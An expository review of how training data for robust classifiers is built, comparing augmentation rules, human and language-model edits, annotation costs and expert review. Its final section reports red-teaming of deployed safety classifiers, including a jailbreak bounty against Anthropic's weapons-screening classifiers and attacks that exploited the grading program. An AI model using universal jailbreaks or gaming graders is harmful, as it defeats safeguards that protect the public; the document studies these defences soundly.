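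Even when a label needs checking, a non-expert can do it, because almost anyone can tell a horse from a dog. Experts would matter more for wrist movements or tissue samples, but none of these leaderboards covers such a task. A leaderboard that did would need experts to relabel the altered test inputs, even if no expert helped with the training. If the labels were copied from the original inputs, a robot that still classified a movement as "assembling" after it had been altered into a reach would be scored as robust.

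## Comparisons of data augmentation by hand, by rule and by language model

A hand-built augmentation rule gives an altered example the same label as the original, as adversarial training does, but only for changes that a designer has judged harmless. Liu and Liu argue that an expert in the loop spares the designer from making these judgments. This is an advantage only if such rules are harder to supply than labels or work less well.

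### A rule about stain colour

Before examining tissue under a microscope, pathologists usually stain it with two dyes, hematoxylin and eosin. How dark the dyes come out depends on the hospital's procedure. If the slides come from only a few hospitals, colour may happen to correlate with diagnosis, and a classifier can learn to use it. A rule can counter this by randomly changing the strength of the two dyes in the training images while keeping the labels. The rule encodes the knowledge that the diagnosis depends on the shapes of the cells and not on the stain colour.

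In *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) tested this rule and two others. They call an augmentation targeted if it randomises the irrelevant features that differ between places and preserves the relevant ones. Generic augmentations, such as random crops and rotations, use no knowledge of the task.

Their second task was to identify animals photographed by fixed cameras. A program cut out each animal and pasted it onto a background from another camera, but only if that camera had also photographed the species. Habitat is relevant because a wild elephant is very unlikely to appear in a Guatemalan forest, but the number of trees in the background is not. For birdsong, the program pasted each call onto another recording from the same region and imitated different microphone settings.

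The table shows results at places that weren't in the training data. The animal and bird scores are F1 averaged over species, and the tissue score is accuracy.

| Training data | No augmentation | Best rival method | Pasting that ignores habitat | Targeted rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals, 243 cameras | 30.2 | 33.3 | 34.7 | 36.5 |
| Birdsong, 9 microphones | 27.8 | 31.8 | 33.7 | 37.8 |
| Tissue, 3 hospitals | not listed | 75.3 | not applicable | 90.5 |

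On each dataset, the targeted rule beat all the competing methods, including generic augmentations and methods that try to remove every difference between places. Pasting animals and calls onto any background discarded useful information about habitat but still beat the competing methods, so a rule can be worth using even if it is imperfect.

The 15-point gain on tissue shrinks with a better starting model. When Gao and colleagues applied the rule to CLIP, a large model pretrained on images and text, its score on tissue rose from 96.0% to 97.1%. CLIP had apparently learned most of what the rule provides from pretraining on a great deal of other data. On the animal photographs, the rule added 2 points to CLIP's score.

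They also explain why more data from the same places is a poor substitute, using linear regression with unlimited data from each of D places. Suppose p features differ between places. Without augmentation, the model's excess error at new places (its error beyond that of the best possible model) is on average at least

$$\Big(1-\frac{D}{p}\Big)\,C$$

where C is the excess error of a model that ignores all p features. With 50 places, 500 irrelevant features and 5 relevant ones, that is 90% of C. Generic augmentation doesn't improve this bound. A targeted rule removes the 500 irrelevant features, so the model has to learn only 5 from its 50 places, and the excess error then falls roughly in proportion to (log D)/D. When data are scarce the contrast is less stark, and generic augmentation did help in their simulations with 5,000 examples.

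### When a rule is worth more than labels

A pathologist can say in one sentence that a classifier should ignore colour, and a program can then recolour each of 10,000 slides 100 times to produce a million labelled examples. These examples all train the classifier to do the same thing, which is to ignore colour. Labelling thousands more slides from the same three hospitals might not train it to do that at all, because those slides would have the same link between colour and diagnosis.

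Liu and Liu object that a rule suits only a few related tasks, and they are partly right. Each of the three datasets needed its own rule, and the pasting rules also needed animal outlines and boxes around the bird calls. Still, a designer makes these decisions once, while an expert in the loop has to answer new questions in every round.

People can write a rule only if they have noticed the spurious feature and a program can change it without changing anything else. The first condition fails for the pneumonia patients whose asthma seemed to protect them, if nobody has noticed the pattern. For the robot that has seen only right-handed reaches, a program could mirror every recording and keep the label. This works if the bench is symmetrical. If the robot's arm stands on the right, a mirrored reach ends in empty space on the left, and the rule mislabels every mirrored recording.

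No simple rule can turn an assembling movement into a reach at exactly the right point, because the designer would need to know the correct decision boundary to write it. Here an expert's labels supply information about that boundary that the designer can't.

Simulation extends what rules can do. In *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) defined a 14-dimensional space of road scenes for a network that detects cars. The dimensions include the background, the number and position of the cars, and the brightness. A program picks a scene, renders it from a stock of 35 backgrounds and 36 car models, and adds it to the training data only if the network gets it wrong. The label is correct because the program placed the cars itself. Distance in this space corresponds to differences that people can see, unlike distance in pixels.

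The program records each failure in an "error table", where the user can find patterns, for example that the network misses white cars driving away on forest roads. This is a more direct explanation than a record of the expert's reasons for each label, because it describes where the network fails. Dreossi and colleagues report that their method beat traditional augmentation, but they both trained and tested the network on generated images. Their designer also had to do the work that Liu and Liu want to avoid, including marking where a car can stand on each road.

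### Reviews rewritten by hand

Fewer such rules exist for text. Almost anyone can turn a favourable film review into a hostile one, but there are too many ways to do it to list them all. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, therefore paid crowdworkers to reverse the opinion in reviews while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. Workers spent about five minutes on each rewrite and earned $0.65 for it. The whole project, which also covered sentence pairs, cost $10,778.

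Rewriting is meant to break spurious links between words and labels. In the original reviews, "horror" predicted a bad opinion and "romantic" predicted a good one. A worker who reverses the opinion in a review of a horror film leaves the word "horror" in place, so it appears once with each label and no longer predicts either.

The table shows the accuracy of BERT after training on 3,400 reviews, either all original or half original and half rewritten.

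| Test | All original | Half rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Original film reviews | 90.2% | 88.5% |
| Rewritten film reviews | 86.1% | 95.1% |
| Amazon product reviews | 80.0% | 85.1% |
| Twitter messages | 79.3% | 82.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 85.3% | 89.4% |

The gain on rewritten reviews is unsurprising, since the training data contained the same kind of text. The last three rows are better evidence because they cover outside sources. Across five types of model and these three sources, models trained on rewritten data did better than those trained on the same amount of original data in 14 of 15 comparisons. They did slightly worse on ordinary film reviews.

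### Too few kinds of edit

The success didn't carry over to natural language inference, which uses pairs of passages and claims. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained RoBERTa on 8,300 pairs collected by Kaushik and colleagues, of which 1,700 were originals and the rest edits. They compared it with RoBERTa trained on 8,300 ordinary pairs, and the two did about equally well on text from other sources. Adding the edits to the 1,700 originals helped, but so would adding the same number of ordinary pairs. If an edit takes as long as writing a new example, as earlier work had found, there is no obvious reason to pay for edits.

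One likely cause is a lack of variety. The edited set contained 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set, because each edited example repeats most of the original text.

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, prove for a linear model that editing too few of the relevant features can produce a worse model than making no edits at all. Suppose a passage mentions two children eating pizza, and a worker makes the claim "the two children are eating" false by changing "eating" to "drinking". Every other word now appears once with each label, so a simple model that counts words will give weight only to the verb and none to "two", although changing "two" to "three" would also have made the claim false. The edit doesn't distinguish irrelevant words from relevant ones that the worker left alone.

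They then sorted the real edits by type and trained RoBERTa on one type at a time, always with 1,400 examples. The model trained only on edits that inserted words scored 79% on new edits of that type, compared with 75% for a model trained on ordinary pairs. On edits that changed a negation, it scored 55%, while the model trained on ordinary pairs scored 69%. Accuracy on outside text rose when they mixed more types of edit without adding examples.

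Edited data beat ordinary data only up to about 2,000 examples. On text from outside the dataset, BERT did about equally well with either (60.2% with edits, 59.7% without), while the stronger RoBERTa did worse with edits (70.0% with, 73.8% without). Better pretrained models may already use the features that the edits were meant to highlight.

Claims with words like "not" were already more likely to contradict the passage, and the edits even strengthened this spurious link. Joshi and He tested the effect by adding "and false is not true" to claims, which leaves their meaning unchanged. Accuracy on the altered claims was 57.5% after training on ordinary pairs and 49.6% after training on edited ones. Huang and colleagues found the same weakness. The damage came from habits that the editors shared. Wrong labels are an unlikely cause, because other workers had checked the labels of the edited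 pairs.

Editing may have helped more with film reviews because they are long. Reversing a review usually means changing many phrases, while a ten-word claim needs only one change. This is a guess, because the two lines of work also used different tests. Crowdworkers did the editing in both. Huang and colleagues suggest that experts could direct crowdworkers towards particular weaknesses, which seems sensible, but they did not test this.

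### Edits by language models

A language model can edit a text in seconds to change its class, but the edit may not work. If a program then gives the text the opposite label without checking, the label will be wrong, as it is when a program copies the original label onto a text whose class has changed.

*People Make Better Edits* (Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2023) compared human and machine edits as training data for classifiers that detect sexism and hate speech. Trained crowdworkers had edited the sexist messages, and expert annotators the hate speech. Three programs, including the ChatGPT of the time, edited the same messages. When tested on data from other sources, classifiers trained with the experts' edits were best at detecting hate speech, and those trained with ChatGPT's edits were close behind. For sexism, classifiers trained with a mixture of human and machine edits did best.

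The researchers then labelled 100 edits from each program for each task. ChatGPT failed to change the class in 14% of its sexism edits and 42% of its hate speech edits, and the two older programs failed more often. One of them changed "more" to "less" in "Men are more willing to take risks than women", and the sentence was still sexist. Earlier researchers had checked the human edits and removed the invalid ones, but nobody had checked the machine edits before training, so part of the experts' advantage may come from the checking.

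*iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026), a more recent comparison, gives opposite results on two tasks. The researchers had a language model edit a text repeatedly, with feedback after each attempt, until a classifier changed its answer. They then trained classifiers on the original texts plus either these edits or human ones. The table shows the best of six versions of their method on each test, which slightly favors the machine edits.

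| Test | No edits | Human edits | Best machine edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 77.9% | 92.7% | 93.1% |
| Film reviews rewritten by people | 50.1% | 91.3% | 90.9% |
| Sentence pairs | 40.9% | 58.4% | 44.1% |
| Sentence pairs with claims rewritten by people | 33.9% | 57.0% | 36.9% |

Wang and colleagues call the advantage of human edits marginal, which is true for the film reviews but not for the sentence pairs, where it is 14 points on the ordinary test and 20 on the rewritten one. An accuracy of 36.9% is barely better than guessing among three possible answers.

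The stopping rule might explain the difference. The program accepts an edit as soon as the classifier's answer changes. If the edit only fooled the classifier, the text should keep its original label, but the program gives it the new one. Such labelling mistakes seem more likely with sentence pairs, where one word can separate "definitely true" from "possibly true", than with opinions about films. The editing model was also fairly small, with 7 billion parameters, so a stronger one might narrow the gap.

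Checking the edits automatically can help. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) examines opinions about particular aspects of a product or service. On pairs of original and edited texts, a classifier scored 62.8 with no added edits, 64.1 with edits from a word list, 68.7 with edits from a simple prompt, and 74.6 with edits that had passed automatic checks. The word-list edits slightly lowered ordinary accuracy. In *Macro* (2026), a study of edits in several languages, a weaker editing method lowered accuracy on both datasets, by 0.8% and 2.2%. Neither result includes a comparison with human edits.

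Preserving a label seems easier than changing it. Among the label-preserving edits that Ravuru and Srivastava had checked, 98% of online comments and 90% of sentence pairs kept the correct label. The failures were mostly subtle shifts towards "neither", which a quick check could easily miss.

Machines, like people, have trouble producing varied text. *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (2026) reports many near-duplicates in generated text, and for two grammar tasks the researchers often had to generate 3 to 25 times more text than they needed. Allowing larger edits may help. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) let a program rewrite reviews more freely, and in some settings the results were better than those from minimal edits by people. This supports the explanation that minimal edits cover too little.

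Language models are much cheaper than people, although the available figures are for labels, not edits. *Hide and Seek in Noise Labels* (2025) puts a ChatGPT label at less than $0.003, about a twentieth of the price of a crowdworker's label. *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (2025) warns that training on such labels does more harm than the modest drop in accuracy suggests. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) spends the same budget on human and machine-made judgements of which of two chatbot answers is better. The machine-made data led at small budgets. As budgets grew, human data caught up on helpfulness but still trailed on summarisation. If the same holds for edits, machines would be the better choice for small projects and people might be worth paying for in large ones, but nobody seems to have tested this for classifiers.

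### Imitating human attackers

People can also supply a limited number of examples for a program to imitate. In *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023) used the 16,900 human-written examples from the first round of *Adversarial NLI* to train a language model to write similar claims for a given passage and label. In a second version, a small classifier steered each word towards the intended label. The language model was no better at the task than the classifier it was meant to improve, so any benefit had to come from imitating the human examples.

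They compared these imitations with TextFooler, a program that swaps important words for similar ones. The table shows accuracy on human attacks from all three rounds after adding each kind of data to the training.

| Added to the first-round human attacks | Correct labels | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 44.1% | 32.5% | 29.4% |
| Word swaps by TextFooler | 51% | 24.1% | 27.9% | 30.3% |
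| Direct imitations | 39% | 48.2% | 39.1% | 40.2% |
| Steered imitations | 78% | 50.1% | 43.4% | 39.9% |

Imitations of human examples improved accuracy on later attacks by about 7 to 11 points, while word swaps mostly reduced it. The imitator needed about 1,000 human examples to improve accuracy on both later rounds. On hate speech, the gains were much smaller, and only the steered version helped against later rounds.

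The second column suggests that wrong labels are not the main problem. The direct imitations had more wrong labels than the word swaps, but they helped and the word swaps didn't. Sinha and colleagues call this surprising and offer no firm explanation. *COCO-Counterfactuals* (2023) reports a consistent finding for a different task, matching images with captions. Its results were similar with and without the generated pairs that people had labelled incorrectly. Correct labels evidently don't make the wrong kind of example useful, and good examples can sometimes help despite wrong labels.

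These scores are still low, and the later attacks were written against other models. Nobody attacked the retrained classifier, so the imitations may have protected it against old attacks without making new ones harder to find. Accuracy on ordinary sentence pairs also fell.

### What knowledge goes in, and how mistakes spread

| Method | Knowledge required | When | Effect of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
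| Generic augmentation | Which standard changes are harmless | Before training | Can damage relevant features throughout the data |
| Targeted rule | Which differences between places are irrelevant | Before training | Affects every example the rule changes |
| Scene generator | What can vary in the world | Before training | Leaves whole situations out |
| Human edits | How to change the class of one example | For each example | One wrong label, or a new spurious feature if editors share a habit |
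| Edits by a language model | The same, plus a way to check the result | For each example | Can repeat across thousands of edits |
| Imitated attacks | About 1,000 or more human attacks | Before generation | Multiplies the attackers' habits and gaps |
| Expert labels near the boundary | The correct class of one input | In every round | One wrong label, from which later searches can start |

Liu and Liu's third argument therefore holds for knowledge about where one class ends and another begins, which is hard to put into a rule, but not for knowledge about what is irrelevant. A pathologist who knows that stain colour doesn't matter can say so once, and asking about it slide by slide would waste the pathologist's time. No study has compared the two methods by having the same expert spend equal hours writing rules and labelling boundary points.

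A wrong augmentation rule does more damage than a wrong label, but it is easier to catch. A pathologist can look at twenty recoloured slides and see whether the cells are still intact, and an engineer watching a few mirrored recordings will notice hands reaching for an arm that isn't there. A recurring error across several thousand individual edits is much harder to see, because each edit looks fine by itself.

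## What expert review costs, measured in hours and money

A project that puts new questions to an expert in every round of training pays for every answer. The bill is the product of six terms:

$$\text{cost}=R\times N\times s\times t\times k\times w$$

R is the number of rounds, N the number of points the search finds per round, s the share of those points sent to an expert, t the time per point, k the number of reviewers per point, and w the hourly pay. In Liu and Liu's method, the designer largely controls R and N by choosing how often training stops for a search and how many starting points each search can use. The distance threshold controls s.

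Suppose a task like the assembly one needs 10 rounds of up to 5,000 points, and one person looks at every point for 10 seconds. That would take up to about 139 hours. Ten seconds is realistic for a simple judgement. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) paid six crowdworkers for 26 hours to make 8,150 judgements about short comments, or one every 11 seconds. At the same pay of £9 an hour, 139 hours would cost about £1,250, or $1,670.

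Now suppose that the points are tissue images and that two specialists each study every image for two minutes. Together they would spend 3,333 hours, roughly a full working year each. At £9 an hour that would cost £30,000 ($40,000), but specialists would charge more. The contractors who attacked the injury classifier earned about $37 an hour, judging by the $8 cost of each tool-assisted failure. At that rate the review would cost about $123,000, and every further $10 an hour would add $33,000.

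Sending only a tenth of the points to the specialists would cut all these figures by 90%, but the program would then copy the other labels unchecked. The formula also omits the search's computing time, which was longer than the labelling time in Liu and Liu's larger tasks.

### How the terms change as the classifier improves

When people write the attacks, finding each failure takes more time and money as the classifier improves. In *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) paid crowdworkers to write questions that a question-answering model would get wrong. The workers fooled the model with 1.86% of their questions, compared with 8.8% for an older, weaker model in earlier work. Each failure therefore took about 54 questions to find instead of about 11, although stricter checking explains some of the difference. The median time per confirmed failure was 81 minutes, which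 costs about £12 at £9 an hour.

Bartolo and colleagues also had three other workers check every question, which added about 160 checks per confirmed failure. A project that needs only failures could skip most of these checks by reviewing only the questions that seemed to have fooled the model.

A program that searches for the decision boundary doesn't have this problem, because even an excellent classifier has a boundary. But as that boundary approaches the correct one, the points on it become harder for an expert to classify, so each point takes more time to review and the project may need more reviewers.

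In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) measured how much harder such cases are for experts. They asked five political scientists to label texts from two published studies in their own fields. The 20 texts from each study were the ten on which 13 language models agreed most and the ten on which they agreed least. Pairs of experts gave the same yes-or-no label 93% of the time on the easy texts and 60% on the hard ones, where tossing coins would give 50%. The sample is small, but the drop is large and fits the injury project, where labellers disagreed far more often about attacks than about ordinary snippets.

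### What a majority vote can repair

Experts look much more reliable on cases that nobody selected for difficulty. In *AI vs. Human Moderators*, Levi, Levi and colleagues (2025) had professional reviewers check 1,500 social media videos for content that some advertisers avoid, such as drugs or deaths. A senior colleague's checks found that the reviewers caught 97% of the risky videos, and that 98% of the videos they flagged were risky. The researchers work for a company in this business, and the senior colleague looked at finished reviews instead of labelling the videos blind, which probably inflates these figures.

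Experts don't always agree with each other. In *Towards Cost-Efficient Video Dataset Construction with Large Language Models* (2026), one domain expert agreed more with a non-expert than with the other domain expert.

The usual remedy is to ask three people and take the majority. If each is wrong with probability p and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

$$3p^2(1-p)+p^3$$

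If three reviewers each err independently 10% of the time, their majority is wrong 2.8% of the time, at triple the price of one reviewer. Near a decision boundary, though, errors aren't independent, because the same points mislead everyone. If reviewers are wrong 2% of the time on four fifths of the points and 42% of the time on the rest, their overall error rate is still 10%, but a majority of three is wrong 7.7% of the time. On the difficult fifth, which a search for the boundary tends to find, the majority is wrong 38% of the time.

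The political scientists' answers give a rough estimate of how often experts err. If every text has one right label and experts err independently on texts of the same difficulty, 93% agreement on the easy texts means that each expert is wrong about 3.5% of the time, and 60% agreement on the hard ones means about 28%. A majority vote of three experts would reduce these rates to 0.4% and 19%. Tripling the price would therefore remove nine tenths of the errors on the easy texts, but only a third on the hard ones.

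Majority voting can make a label less accurate when experts share a mistaken belief. If 60% of biologists would misjudge a certain follicle because of its size, a majority of three gets it wrong 65% of the time.

Some of the disagreement comes from unclear rules, which need fixing only once. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the labelling instructions for one study to include clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement among three doctoral students rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But an arbitrary rule can also make people agree on the wrong boundary.

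### Fewer and better-chosen questions

In the best case, active learning cuts the number of labels exponentially, as binary search does when finding a single boundary. MIT's lecture notes *Growing or Compressing Datasets* point out that retraining a large model after every answer takes too much computing. Developers therefore ask for labels in batches, so an answer can't influence the other questions in its batch.

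Measured savings vary widely. Hakimi and colleagues trained classifiers to detect hostility towards immigrants in German comments on TikTok. With 3,800 human labels, which cost $316, one of their classifiers scored 72.6 (an F1 score averaged over the two classes). With 530 labels, which cost $44, it scored 70.3 when the program selected the comments with the least certain predictions and 67.7 when it selected comments at random. Most of the saving came from accepting a slightly lower score, and a smaller part came from selecting comments by uncertainty.

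Across four classifiers and four ways of choosing which comments to label, active learning had no reliable advantage over random choice. One likely reason is that a language model had already removed comments unrelated to immigration, so a good selection method had fewer irrelevant comments to skip.

*Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (joejoe1313, 2025), a blogger's summary of work at Google, describes a much larger saving. A language model first labels a large pool of advertisements. A program then finds clusters where the two classes overlap, and experts label only examples from those clusters. After retraining, the cycle repeats. Between 250 and 450 expert labels replaced about 100,000 crowd labels with no loss of performance.

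At the 8.3 cents per label that Hakimi and colleagues paid, 100,000 crowd labels would cost $8,300. The same money would buy 450 expert labels at about $18 each, enough to pay two specialists $277 an hour each to spend two minutes on every example. Experts are therefore affordable, at least for a task like this one. However, the project changed both who gave the labels and which examples they saw, so the result doesn't show whether crowdworkers could have done as well on the same 450 examples.

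Experts can also spend their time improving the codebook, the written set of rules for labelling. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, worked with two experts who had spent six months refining a codebook for tutoring transcripts. The researchers had six language models apply its earliest version to 6,595 utterances. Experts then labelled some of the utterances on which the models disagreed most and gave their reasons, and a language model used these to revise the rules.

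Revising the rules took a few additional hours of expert time. Language models that followed the revised rules matched the experts' agreed labels 64.9% of the time, compared with 57.8% for the original codebook, which had taken six months. When experts instead answered general questions about the rules, the models matched 60.5% of the labels at best. Two automatic methods of improving the instructions without experts did worse than the original codebook. The improvement evidently depended on the experts' knowledge, but most of the six months spent on the codebook may have been unnecessary. Even with the revised rules, more than a third of the labels were wrong, which is too many for a safety classifier.

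### Assistants for people who write attacks

Bartolo and colleagues tested a different way to save time, a generative annotation assistant. This is a model that suggests a question, which the worker can accept, edit or reject. In some versions it also suggests the answer. The researchers collected 2,000 checked questions in each of 20 settings and trained the same type of model on each set. The table shows four of these settings, with the trained models' F1 scores in the last two columns.

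| Setting | Time per question | Questions that fooled the model | Time per confirmed failure | Score on earlier human attacks | Score on outside datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 57 seconds | 0.63% | 192 minutes | 21.1 | 52.0 |
| Attacks without an assistant | 62 seconds | 1.86% | 81 minutes | 26.9 | 58.8 |
| Assistant offers its likeliest questions | 39 seconds | 5.63% | 16 minutes | 30.7 | 55.9 |
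| Assistant offers questions the model gets wrong | 44 seconds | 9.46% | 11 minutes | 30.3 | 55.2 |

The best assistant cut the time per confirmed failure by 86%. At £9 an hour, a failure would cost about £1.70 instead of £12. The resulting data helped more against earlier human attacks but less on outside datasets, where unassisted attacks gave the highest score. The price of a failure is a poor measure of its value, because some failures are more useful for training than others.

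Both assistants in the table were trained on questions people wrote to fool earlier models, so they reduce the need for human attackers but don't remove it. The workers were also not experts. A nurse might gain less from an assistant that has little medical information, or more if the assistant handles the wording and the nurse makes the medical judgements.

Models trained on adversarial questions did better on outside datasets than models trained on ordinary questions, unlike in the $50,000 randomised study. The results may differ partly because workers could submit questions that failed to fool the model and because the training sets were small.

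### Language models as annotators

A language model can also supply the labels. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* puts the price of an example with three crowd labels at £0.41. A model running on the researchers' own machines would cost at most about $0.0025 per example, while an expensive commercial model would save little, at about $0.36.

In their hate-speech study, Hakimi and colleagues directly tested whether cheap labels produce good classifiers. They collected comments from the TikTok accounts of six German political parties and used a language model to pick out 25,974 about immigration. Six crowdworkers labelled 5,000 of these. One person labelled each of the 3,800 training comments, while three or six people labelled each of the 1,200 test comments and the majority label was used. Two language models, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5, labelled the whole collection. The researchers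 then trained four small classifiers ten times each on each set of labels and tested them against the human majority labels.

| Training labels | Number | Cost | German-BERT | ModernGBERT | GBERT | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 3,800 | $316 | 74.0 | 72.6 | 73.5 | 72.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3,800 | $4 | 73.6 | 76.0 | 73.6 | 72.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 24,774 | $28 | 71.8 | 77.1 | 75.9 | 75.2 |
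| Qwen3.5 | 24,774 | about $73 | 73.9 | 74.8 | 72.4 | 73.0 |

With equal numbers of labels, GPT-5.2 did about as well as the crowdworkers or better. With all its labels, it beat them by 2.4 to 4.5 points on three of the four classifiers, at about a tenth of the cost. Qwen3.5 roughly matched the crowdworkers. Filtering the comments cost another $6, which hardly changes the cost comparison.

The crowdworkers were at a disadvantage because only one of them labeled each training comment, and their standards differed. In the main round, one worker called 37% of comments hostile and another 16%. Collecting three labels per training comment would have evened out these differences but tripled the price.

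Human knowledge also shaped the model's labels. Human and machine annotators answered two questions: whether the comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy, and whether it portrays immigrants negatively. The researchers had split the task this way after people given a single question hardly agreed with each other. The split also helped GPT-5.2, which marked 62% of comments about welfare and economic competition as hostile when given one question and 34% when given two. On 3,800 labels, the two-question version improved every classifier by 1.8 to 5.0 points.

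Some errors remained even with the better questions. Every version of the language models marked comments about border control as hostile more often than people did, by 45 to 63 percentage points. There were too few of these comments to affect the overall score, so a developer who looked only at that score would miss the problem. Buying more labels from the same model would repeat the error.

Classifiers trained on human labels made between 2% and 14% of their errors with confidence above 90%. The range was 11% to 30% with GPT-5.2's labels and 21% to 39% with Qwen3.5's. This matters for safety because a system that sends only low-confidence cases to human reviewers would miss a larger share of the errors when the classifier was trained on either model's labels.

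### Where experts checked the models

Hakimi and colleagues compare language models with crowdworkers, so their study can't show that the models can replace experts. A domain expert relabeled 120 of the test comments without seeing the earlier labels, and agreed with the crowd majority on 88.3% and with Qwen3.5 on 75.8%. In 26 of the 29 disagreements with Qwen3.5, the model labeled the comment hostile and the expert didn't, often because the expert distinguished a strict view on immigration policy from contempt for immigrants. The study doesn't report the expert's agreement with GPT-5.2, whose labels produced the best classifiers.

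Other comparisons with experts gave different results. In the study by Nakamura and colleagues, language models agreed with the political scientists 90% of the time on easy texts and 56% on hard ones, only about four points less than the experts agreed with each other. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) found that a language model labelled evaluative language more accurately than linguists in training and about as well as a senior researcher, but agreement was too low for human or machine labels to be reliable training data. In the video project, replacing any of the four human annotators with a language model significantly lowered the panel's agreement.

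In a study by Levi and colleagues, professional reviewers had an F1 score of 0.98 and cost $974, while the best models scored 0.91, one of them for $28. The true gap in scores may now be smaller, because the models date from 2024 and early 2025 and the reviewers' own labels served as the standard. One model caught 98% of the risky videos but raised many false alarms. If people reviewed only the roughly 960 videos it flagged, the total cost would fall to about $680. Assuming the model and the reviewers make unrelated mistakes, about 5% of risky videos would then be missed, compared with 3% for people alone.

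Model labels are so cheap that it is harder to justify paying people to label ordinary examples. Having two specialists each spend two minutes on an example at $37 an hour costs $2.47, enough to buy about 2,300 labels from GPT-5.2. An expert's label is worth that much only if it corrects an error the model makes consistently, as with border control. Even then, the expert's time would probably be better spent writing the missing distinction down as a rule, as with stain colour.

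It is also unclear whether the hardest examples should go to experts. *DT-Guard* (2026) describes training data for a classifier that screens conversations with chatbots. A language model relabels public safety datasets, and repeated votes settle conflicts with the original labels. Experts check only the cases where the votes unanimously favour a correction. Examples with split votes are labelled "borderline" without expert review. This saves money on the questions that experts are least likely to agree about, but experts never see the examples that Liu and Liu would have sent them.

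## What deployed safety classifiers show

Companies that run chatbots have to screen far more text than experts could read. Some now rely less on people to label individual examples and more on people to write rules, which a language model uses to generate training data or classify text directly.

Human labels were still central to this work in 2022. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's moderation system, which flags sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. Annotators followed detailed written instructions, which the researchers revised after regular sessions on borderline cases. For each category, auditors checked ten examples that annotators had labelled harmful and ten that the model scored as probably harmful. A random sample would have contained almost no harmful examples, since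 self-harm, for instance, appeared in only 0.04% of sampled prompts.

Because harmful text was so rare, the choice of examples to label mattered a great deal. When a program picked mostly examples that the current model scored as harmful or classified with low confidence, roughly 40% were harmful, compared with 3.4% of randomly chosen ones. The classifier also improved more in every category than it did with random examples. Hakimi and colleagues didn't find this advantage with comments already filtered for relevance.

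Before each release, OpenAI's staff also attacked the classifier. They found that it treated the "#" sign as evidence of hate, probably because many of its hateful training examples were tweets. It also tended to react to the word "black", even in a sentence about cats. The researchers responded by filling sentence templates such as "[subject] is selfish" with either a demographic group or an object such as a blanket. Adding 69,000 curated examples of this kind raised the score for detecting hate from 0.417 to 0.551, where 1 is perfect. The score for graphic violence fell from 0.165 to 0.093, but that category is so rare that the drop may be noise. Markov and colleagues valued this red teaming but wrote that doing it internally for every new version was "not a scalable approach".

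### Rules that generate the training data

Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, went further and replaced most of the labelling with written rules. *Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system meant to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The developers build it in stages:

1. They write a "constitution" that lists categories of harmful and harmless content. Recipes for mustard are allowed, for example, and recipes for mustard gas are not. Three named contributors supplied expertise on the kinds of harm involved.
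2. A language model trained to be helpful without refusing writes requests and answers for every category. Each example gets its label from its category.
3. Programs translate, paraphrase and otherwise vary the examples, and the labels stay the same.
4. The developers train one classifier on requests and another on answers, adding harmless text from contractors. The second classifier scores an answer while the chatbot is still writing it and can stop it midway.
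5. People and programs attack the guarded chatbot, and the developers revise the rules where it fails.

Label copying, the third stage, was weak near the boundary between the categories. For one version, the developers also used data from a program that invented attacks, which helped. They left such data out of a later version because the supposedly harmless examples were so similar to the harmful categories that they made the training data noisier. An expert could have relabelled those examples, but the developers don't report trying this.

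Including examples generated from the harmless half of the constitution made the classifiers over 40% more robust, even though the training data already contained other harmless text. This is probably because the developers set the blocking threshold so that the classifier blocks few harmless requests. If the classifier has never seen harmless chemistry questions, it gives many of them high scores, so the developers have to raise the threshold, and more harmful requests get through.

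### Thousands of hours of attacks

The main danger for such a system is a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets the chatbot to answer nearly all forbidden questions in detail. Anthropic invited 405 people to look for one and offered up to $15,000 per report. About 183 actively participated. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, so Anthropic reported the total as more than 3,000. The estimate relies partly on participants' own reports of their hours, so it may be too high. Anthropic paid out $95,000, or about $20 per estimated hour.

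None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten forbidden questions, even when an answer counted if it had at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. Nine contained answers to more than six. The best attacks mostly exploited the program that graded the answers, so the classifiers may have done better than these figures suggest.

However, this version of the system refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a chatbot to be useful. The developers then built a more practical version with more harmless rules, more training data and smaller classifiers, and tested it mainly with 10,000 machine-made attacks. The classifiers cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, according to Anthropic's announcement of *Constitutional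 Classifiers*. The classifiers also added 23.7% to the computing required. The thousands of hours of human attacks were made on the earlier version, not the one with the low refusal rate.

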